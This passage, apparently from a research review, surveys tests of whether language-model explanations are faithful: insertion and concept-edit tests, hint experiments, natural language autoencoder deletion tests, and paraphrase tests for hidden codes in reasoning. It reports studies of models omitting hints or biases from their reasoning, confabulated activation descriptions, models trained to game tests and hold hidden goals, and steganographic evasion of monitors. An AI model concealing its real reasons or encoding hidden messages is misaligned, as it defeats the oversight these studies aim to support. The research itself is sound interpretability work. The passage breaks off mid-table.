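Siegel and colleagues' correction, the correlational counterfactual test, compares how far each insertion moves the answer probabilities with whether the rationale mentions it. They measure the shift by the total variation distance between the probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

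$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$$

Moving 70% of the probability from one answer to another gives a distance of 0.7. This is also fairer than counting changed answers, because a shift from 49% to 51% can change the answer while a shift from 1% to 49% may not. If $I_i$ is the distance for insertion $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 when the rationale mentions it and 0 otherwise, the score is their correlation:

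$$\text{CCT}=\frac{\sum_i(I_i-\bar I)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

In the table, the selective rationale scores 0.97. The copied question gets no credit, because a mention rate that never varies can't correlate with anything. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero.)

The correction made a large difference for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its rationales failed the insertion test least often on ECQA, at 24%, compared with 29% on e-SNLI. But its correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA rationales were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

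*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes how the correlation can also be biased. Because few random insertions change an answer, mentioning insertions that had no effect lowers the correlation sharply. Suppose 10 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, concise rationales mention 50% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990, and detailed rationales mention 90% and 45%. The gap is 45 points in both cases, but a simplified correlation that considers only whether the answer changed is 0.20 for the concise rationales and 0.09 for the detailed ones.

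In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues therefore asked each model for explanations of five lengths and plotted the two mention rates against each other. The score is the area under the curve, where 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. However, the tasks were common-sense questions, on which an accurate model has little reason to give a false explanation. Siegel and colleagues warn that models might still conceal reasons that people would disapprove of. Matching words also can't show whether an explanation uses a word sensibly.

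### Changing a concept

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues change whole concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms, which people usually worry about more than single adjectives. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

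To do this systematically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions that remove or replace each one. They then estimate two quantities for each concept. The causal effect is how much the distribution of answers changes, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that resampling studies use. For a question $x$ and a concept $C$ that can take $n$ other values $c'$,

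$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac1n\sum_{c'}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

where $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question after the edit and $y$ the answer. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts. To reduce noise, the researchers pool information from similar concepts and questions.

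In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
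| How rich each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that both men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often picked the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training taught the model to avoid such judgments when a question mentions social groups. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, so a good correlation doesn't rule out an important omission.

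On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank the models reliably. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. For a patient with signs of an eating disorder, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had little effect.

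*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for such omissions. A language model proposes concepts that might affect the decision, and the program tests each on hundreds or thousands of paired inputs. It flags a concept if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the concept in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changes. Dismissing the concept as irrelevant also counts as citing it.

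They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt too high in one and acceptable in the other. The flagged effects in hiring were also small, about 3 to 5 points, and favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black people. Across all tasks, about a third of the flagged effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some need further testing.

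### Planting a hint

Hint experiments add something to the prompt that is strong enough to change many of a model's answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their traces, the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

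*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, reports a later version of the test on models trained to write long reasoning traces. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates are low, but the training seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

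*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint. Young ran each question with and without the hint and kept the 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

The kind of hint mattered, and so did the way of counting. A second method accepted any trace that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models:

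| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. The trace "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" contains the keyword, but Claude looked for traces whose conclusion depended on the hint. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also requires an acknowledgement in the trace that the cue was used, not just that it was present.

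Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% and 59% in two other studies. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 experiment, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed. A disclosure rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies don't show whether models are improving.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's data acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, reports an overall divergence rate of 55.4% between trace and answer.

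Rationales that models write after answering can be even less informative. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small models that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

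A model can follow these simple hints without writing anything down, but more complex hints require a calculation before they reveal an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested both kinds on eleven models. It measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was positive for all eleven models with simple hints. The results were more encouraging with complex hints, where the difference was small except for Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points. This fits the evidence from cutting traces that the text of a trace matters most when the model needs it to work out the answer.

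### Leaving out a cause or stating a false one

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. If a doctor gives three good reasons for a diagnosis and forgets a fourth, the three may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava support the argument with three experiments.

The researchers took traces that had failed the hint test and applied other tests to them. In some models, more than half of these traces passed, meaning that the answer changed when they removed the trace or made the model unlearn one of its steps.

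Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's opinion, this rate approached 90% with 16 traces. That is weaker support than it seems, because a 13% chance of a mention in each trace would give a rate of $1-0.87^{16}$, or 89%, and a person who read one trace would usually see no mention. For hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces barely raised the rate for the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the professor result isn't just luck, but the rate would also barely rise if each trace had a very low chance of mentioning the hint.

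The third experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it, with $x_h$ and $c_h$ the versions with a hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model is given the hinted trace but not the hint. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. As in the resampling experiments on hints, such traces can help produce the answer without giving the reader any way to notice the bias. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the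 indirect effect was negative for hints in metadata.

These experiments also relied on a weak judge. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first experiment using only traces without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation must include all the critical causes, though it doesn't need to describe every computation. If it leaves a critical cause out, people can't use it to understand or predict the model. In the nursing example, someone who believed that age and skills decided the matter would wrongly expect GPT-3.5 to keep choosing the same candidate after the swap. Matton and colleagues likewise treat omitting a concept as an implied claim that it had no influence.

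The reply is convincing for causes that reverse a decision, but it doesn't make every incomplete trace false. Barez and colleagues call a trace that leaves out a mental shortcut "lossy, not false", and one that rationalises a biased answer "actively misleading". In one example of a misleading trace, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate value.

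Experiments can count false reasons separately from omissions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text into a model's reasoning that gives a reason to leave something out of its answer, such as health concerns about Coca-Cola, and then asks the model why it left that out. An explanation that cites the inserted reason counts as disclosure. One that claims Coca-Cola isn't an influential enough brand counts as fabricated, because the model normally includes Coca-Cola without the inserted text. An explanation that does neither goes in a separate category.

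Atanasova and colleagues also check a stated reason by turning it into a new question. One model wrote that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair of sentences, it judged that the second follows from the first, which contradicts its rationale. On ComVE, where the task is to identify which of two sentences defies common sense, between 23% and 40% of rationales failed a similar test. But a model may judge a sentence differently in a new context, so a failure doesn't prove that the stated reason played no part in the original answer.

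## Deleting words from descriptions of a model's activations

An experimenter can check a model's stated reason for a hiring decision by changing the candidate's name and seeing what the model does. Descriptions of activations are harder to check because nobody has a list of what an activation contains. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA) includes a reconstructor that reads the description and can score it again after each deletion, in a single run and without human labels. Interpreting these scores requires some knowledge of how the two halves of an NLA learn to work together.

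### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy, and the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. The reconstructor reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Both copies need training to do these jobs. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because a language model hasn't been trained on activations in place of words.

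The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the text. For example, one text about Korean court politics stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The verbalizer then learns to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude never sees the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text, but this stage usually brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4.

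After that, the two models train together to reduce reconstruction error. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that give better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, with the true activation as its target. FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

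The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

A perfect reconstruction has an error of 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.5 gives an error of 1.

A low error doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while their FVE went up. The recipe therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting style. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works: the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with the ones it had just after the warm start. If $\pi$ is the verbalizer and $\pi_0$ its warm-started version, training maximises

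$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the logarithm of the error first, which doesn't affect which of two descriptions scores better.)

Much of a description's form therefore comes from the instructions to Claude. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers released for open models write 130 tokens on average and at most 150. The three-part format of the Gemma descriptions, with a last paragraph about the current token, closely follows the list that Claude was told to write, so it isn't evidence that Gemma organises its activations in three parts.

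### Training as a deletion test

Joint training itself removes some useless text. Researchers who trained NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tested this by planting irrelevant remarks in Claude's lists. In one run, they ended every list with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 rounds, about 12% of the run.

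A sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, and it uses up part of a 150-token allowance. The verbalizer could get a better score by using those tokens for text that varied between activations. The penalty for drifting should have favoured keeping the sentence, since it was part of the starting style, but the gain from dropping it was evidently larger.

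In another run, the researchers told Claude to work a love of Carthage into the lists so thoroughly that it would be hard to remove. One list compared the structure of a sentence about retailers to the city's "legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions contained the name, including one about a graduation at Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for the city.

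These results suggest that a remark that survives training usually helps the reconstructor in some way, but not that it is true. NLAs that start from deliberately false lists go on making mostly false claims. Training also doesn't remove everything useless, since it puts hardly any pressure on the verbalizer to drop a filler word that takes up only one token.

### Which paragraph matters

The Gemma 3 12B test used an NLA that had already been through this training. In that test, deleting the last paragraph did far more damage than deleting the other two. The experimenter generated descriptions for 20,000 random tokens from ordinary documents and 20,000 from chats.

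Some of that damage could come from the change in format, since the reconstructor normally receives three paragraphs. To test this, the experimenter filled the gap with a paragraph from another description, using the same one each time. This restored the format but was consistently worse than leaving the gap. Because the replacement also added wrong content, the test can't rule out some damage from the change in format, but it gives no sign that this is the main problem.

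The reconstruction errors for different kinds of token suggest why the last paragraph matters so much. Activations were easy to reconstruct for whole words but hard for spaces and punctuation marks. A model that has just read "rhythmic" is probably representing something to do with rhythm, but after a space it could be representing almost anything. The last paragraph usually quotes the current token, which gives a lot of information about the activation when that token is a whole word.

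The Qwen researchers tested the same idea by retraining. They kept only the last paragraph of each of Claude's lists and trained a new NLA starting from those paragraphs. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds, compared with 0.70 after 780 rounds for an NLA that had started from complete lists.

The figure of 0.03 does not measure what the other paragraphs contribute, because the verbalizer could have moved useful content from them into the remaining paragraph during joint training. Deleting a paragraph from a finished description tests whether a reconstructor trained on all three can work without it, while retraining tests whether a shorter starting format can carry nearly as much information. Deleting a paragraph could therefore greatly worsen reconstruction even if a retrained NLA would not need it. Here both tests suggest that the part about the current token can hold most of the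 information that matters for reconstruction.

### Why the first sentence can also come out on top

Another experiment found that the first sentence of a description matters most. The data are in *NLA thought Anchors*, a collection by the user Realmbird on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, a verbalizer wrote 40 descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the first digit of its answer. A companion dataset contains equivalent descriptions for the marker just before the answer.

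The analysis applied Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method to the descriptions. On average, the first sentence had the largest effect on both the reconstruction error and whether the description contained the answer. When Qwen got the problem wrong, the last sentence had the largest effect on whether the answer appeared.

| | Gemma test | *NLA thought Anchors* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
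| Activations | Random tokens in documents and chats | The answer to a mathematics problem, or the marker before it |
| Edit | Delete paragraphs and keep the rest | Rewrite a sentence and everything after it |
| Score | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error, and whether the answer appears |
| Most important part | Last paragraph | First sentence |

All of these differences could matter, but the difference in how the description is edited probably matters most. Rewriting from the first sentence onward replaces the whole description, including the part about the current token. The opening can therefore get a high score because it affects what the verbalizer writes next, even if the reconstructor gets little information from the opening itself. Deleting the opening from a finished description leaves the later sentences unchanged, so the score doesn't include this effect.

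The same collection has some evidence for this explanation. It includes a keep-only test, which gives the reconstructor's error for each sentence, apparently read by itself. In seven descriptions for a problem about bolts of fabric, the first sentences had errors between 0.70 and 0.84, while the sentences about the final token had errors between 0.29 and 0.46. All seven descriptions open by mentioning a structured mathematics format, which would be equally true of nearly every other problem in the set. One problem is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the Gemma test.

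Checking whether the answer appears in a sentence will also produce some coincidental matches when the answer is this short. The right answer to the fabric problem is 3, and the collection marks any sentence containing the digit 3 as containing the answer, including one that quotes the invented sum "3 + 8 + 5 = 16".

Right and wrong answers are also hard to compare. At the marker before the answer, the average cosine between activation and reconstruction was 0.604 when Qwen was right and 0.416 when it was wrong. Broken descriptions, with repeated phrases, garbled tokens or blocks of emoji, appeared only when Qwen was wrong. These failures may partly explain any difference in which sentence matters.

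A simpler deletion test on the same problems removed every mention of the final answer from the descriptions. At the marker, this raised the error more when Qwen was about to give the right answer than when it was about to give a wrong one. At the answer digit, the deletion had about the same effect in both cases. The effect of deleting a word can therefore depend on which token the activation comes from, even when the tokens are adjacent.

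### True claims, false claims and specific claims

A paragraph usually contains several claims, some true and some false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract claims that could be checked against the input text from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Haiku also judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. For the article about Korea, a claim about the theme is that the article concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty. A claim about an entity might name a king, and a claim about a detail might give a quotation.

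About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. A reader can therefore be much more confident in a description's claim that a passage is about Korean history than in its claim about which king the passage mentions. Most false claims were still related to the text.

Deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but part of that gap may be due to how general the claims are. A larger share of the true claims are general statements about the theme, and the theme may affect an activation more than a single name does. Comparing true and false claims of the same kind, such as two claims that each name a person, would help separate the effect of truth from the effect of generality.

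Repetition is another problem. In the rhyming-couplet experiment, the description of Opus 4.6's activations mentions a rabbit in all five paragraphs. Deleting one mention would probably change little, because the reconstructor could get the rabbit from the other four.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, they trust a specific claim more when it appears at several tokens, and otherwise read the descriptions for their themes. The same verbalizer could repeat a mistake at several tokens in a row, so recurrence doesn't independently confirm a claim.

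False claims are even more common in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each claim with the text that the described model had read up to that point. They counted a claim as confabulated if the text contradicted or didn't support it. They also tested whether a judge shown only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

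| Model | Claims without support | Share of tokens in those claims | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The share of unsupported claims may be higher than the share of false ones. Descriptions often predict the next few words, and even a correct prediction could count as unsupported because it goes beyond the text so far, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6. The table still shows that a description can be mostly unsupported and identify the right text almost every time.

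In one example, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description correctly conveys that the text is about a person's real name, but the names it gives, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", are all wrong. Two of the surnames still end much like the real one, so they may well help the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat as training continued, although longer training might be expected to produce more true claims if those help the reconstructor most. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. In the Qwen researchers' ordinary training run, the share of accurate claims fell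 from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Those NLAs were for much smaller models than Opus 4.6, which might explain the difference from the Claude result.

The training objective allows this because the reward depends on the whole description. A helpful phrase can therefore earn a good score for a description that also contains several false ones. A false claim that points to the right subject, like the one about the Korean chronicle, may even be worth keeping, because the reconstruction error doesn't force the verbalizer to state only the true part.

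In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had already trained for 500 rounds and added 50 more, in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. Most other test results held up, although the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. This suggests that many of the false claims carried little useful information. When Bazzani and Mossing used the same reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

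### Single words

The smallest edits delete one word at a time. *NLA Audit bench*, another public collection on Hugging Face, does this for descriptions of 61 to 117 words. It has no documentation, so its methods can only be inferred from its columns. The model names suggest that the activations come from versions of Llama 70B deliberately trained to behave badly, for example by writing code that only works on the tests. For each description, the collection lists the error after deleting each word and a reduced set of words that gives nearly the same error as the full text.

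One description is for the word "is" in "My true purpose is", the start of a sentence that the model has to complete. The full description has an error of 0.432. Keeping only 21 of its words gives an error of 0.472, only slightly worse. The remaining words include "fill-in-the-blank", "incomplete", "sentence", "purpose" and "likely". The deleted words include "true", "confessional" and "ChatGPT's".

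Someone looking for hidden goals would probably have found the deleted words the most interesting. The reconstructor works almost as well without them, either because they add little information about the activation or because the remaining words imply them.

Deleting a single word can even lower the error. In the same description, deleting the opening "The" lowers it from 0.432 to 0.427, and deleting "text" instead lowers it to 0.419. Small changes in wording probably move the reconstruction a little in either direction, which is a more likely explanation than "text" having given the reconstructor seriously wrong information. An increase of 0.01 after deleting some other word would then be poor evidence that the word matters.

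We also need to compare the reduced sets with a sensible baseline. In ten of the collection's descriptions, the reduced set's error is at most 10% above the full text's, which suggests that the author used 10% as the limit. That limit allows an increase of 0.016 for a good reconstruction with an error of 0.16, but 0.116 for a poor one with an error of 1.16, which means far more words can be deleted when the reconstruction is poor.

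The collection also seems to record the error when the reconstructor sees only the first word of a description. This can serve as a rough zero point. The last column of the table below uses it to calculate how much of the full description's improvement the reduced set keeps:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{first word}}-\text{error}_{\text{reduced}}}{\text{error}_{\text{first word}}-\text{error}_{\text{full}}}$$

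| Token | Words kept | Error, full text | Error, reduced | Error, first word only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21 | 0.432 | 0.472 | 1.460 | 96% |
| "assistant", in the label before the model's turn | 1 | 0.894 | 0.981 | 1.788 | 90% |
| Marker that ends a turn | 1 | 1.159 | 1.245 | 1.261 | 16% |

Two of these descriptions shrink to one word, but for different reasons. The description at the marker that ends a turn shrinks to "fragment". This word's error is close to the full description's only because the full description reconstructs the activation badly, doing little better than its own first word, a stray formatting tag. "Fragment" keeps only 16% of that small improvement, which is too little to say that it carries the description's meaning.

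At the token "assistant", the word left is an e-mail address, "assistant@uber.com". The address is probably a confabulation that doesn't appear in the prompt, but it includes the current token and alone provides 90% of the full description's improvement. This looks like the Gemma result on a smaller scale, with most of the usable information in a mention of the current token.

These are individual cases from an undocumented collection, so they can't show how common either pattern is. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a larger test on 598 passages, masking whole classes of words in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. On a similarity score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full descriptions scored 0.84. Masking function words such as "the" and "of" lowered the score to 0.72, while masking content words lowered it to 0.04.

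Part of the second drop may come from the text being mostly masks and function words, which could be hard for the reconstructor to use. But masking the function words also fills the text with masks and causes a much smaller drop, so the content words must carry most of the usable information. This result applies to the content words as a group, so deleting just one of them may still cause only a small drop.

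### When the reader is an auditor

The words that help a reconstructor can differ from those that help a person investigate a model. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this during training. They tested whether descriptions revealed the period in which a book was written, and whether they mentioned a plausible method for a math problem that the model had solved without writing any steps. Performance on both tests rose during the first 100 rounds and then declined, though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with content more useful for reconstruction. A word that an auditor needs can therefore have a low deletion score, and further training may remove it.

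Torrielli and colleagues used a language model as the reader, in a role closer to an auditor's. They generated about 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in a large set of transcripts, and had the reader decide whether each was about the threat under investigation. The threats included hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, lies, and words that a model had learned to keep secret. On three of the four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of the descriptions were relevant.

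An auditor could therefore skip most of the descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple program to choose tokens by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belonged to a user's message or the model's reply. On three datasets, reading descriptions for only the 5% of tokens that the program ranked highest turned up a description of the threat 95.8% as often as reading all of them. Each dataset puts its threats in a fixed part of the conversation, which gave the program an advantage that a real auditor might lack.

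## Paraphrasing, translating and shuffling explanations

Deleting a word removes both its meaning and its wording, so a deletion test can't show which of the two the reader was using. Paraphrase experiments change the wording but keep the meaning, so a reader that relies on the meaning alone should score about the same.

Suppose a verbalizer describes activations from weather reports. It writes "a calm report" when a number is about to follow and "a quiet report" when a place name is. The reconstructor has learned the difference, but a person would read the two phrases as synonyms. A paraphrase that changed both words to "peaceful" would remove the signal and make the reconstruction worse. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography, and most paraphrase experiments test for it.

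A lower score may also mean that the rewriter dropped some content or that the reader is unused to the new style. A rewrite can even help the reader. *Shape of Thought* reports that language models learned more from human-written reasoning after another model paraphrased it into a style closer to their own. In principle, such a benefit could hide the loss of a code.

### Rewording a reasoning trace

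Lanham and colleagues (2023) had two reasons to suspect that models encode information in the wording of their explanations. Training on human ratings may favour short answers, which would reward a model for packing more information into fewer words. It may also penalise some kinds of reasoning, which would reward a model for disguising them.

The researchers had a language model reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. This model was not given the question, so nothing prompted it to add helpful reasoning of its own. The original model then continued each trace from the reworded part and gave an answer. The researchers didn't reword whole traces because the last sentence almost always states the answer, and a paraphrase of it would too.

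Paraphrasing the traces left accuracy close to the original on almost all of the eight tasks, regardless of how much of the trace was reworded. But this test can only detect a code hidden in the wording if the code improves accuracy, and the traces improved accuracy by less than five points on most of the tasks. AQuA was the only task where the traces helped enough that paraphrasing could have lowered accuracy by much.

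A later study, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, applies the idea to the longer traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It uses 10,000 traces written by a version of the model saved early in training, all of which led to right answers in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, and the researchers trained the base model to reason in the paraphrased style. Training on the paraphrases did not degrade performance, whereas a model trained on the originals should have done better if their wording had contained a useful code.

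This design avoids the problem of unfamiliar style, since the model learns to write the kind of text it will read. But 10,000 examples may not be enough to teach a subtle code, and a model has little reason to hide its reasoning about mathematics.

Negative results like these are more convincing if the test can find a code when there is one. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to encode its reasoning, and a score based on paraphrasing flagged it at every paraphrasing setting they tried. A code that a model developed on its own might be harder to catch than one that researchers designed.

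Developers could also use paraphrasing as a safeguard. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a system that rewrites each step of a trace before the model reads it back. A strong version could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a different random one. If the model still performed as well, it would not be relying on anything the rewriting removes. It is unclear how close current models are to this. Rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained for it, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos suggests that training can make a model robust to some kinds of paraphrase.

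Rewording a trace can lower one outside reader's accuracy without detectably changing another's. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), language-model judges read records of failed tasks and pick the step where the error occurred. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 picked the right step in 61.1% of the original records and 62.5% of the reworded ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 58.6% and 58.9%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of a classifier that considers each step independently fell from 100% to 95.8%, so it was relying partly on wording that made no detectable difference to the judges.

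### Training on wrong or irrelevant traces

Other experimenters have changed the traces that a model learns from. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell $n$, the one with the lowest value of

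$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),\qquad h(n)=|x_n-x_{\text{goal}}|+|y_n-y_{\text{goal}}|$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$ is the number still needed if no walls are in the way. A cell seven steps from the start, three columns and two rows away from the goal, has a value of 7 + 5 = 12. The trace records both numbers for every cell the algorithm considers, so a program can check whether each operation is legal.

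The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but gave each maze the trace of a different one. This table shows how often models trained on mazes without loops found a correct path:

| Training examples contain | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
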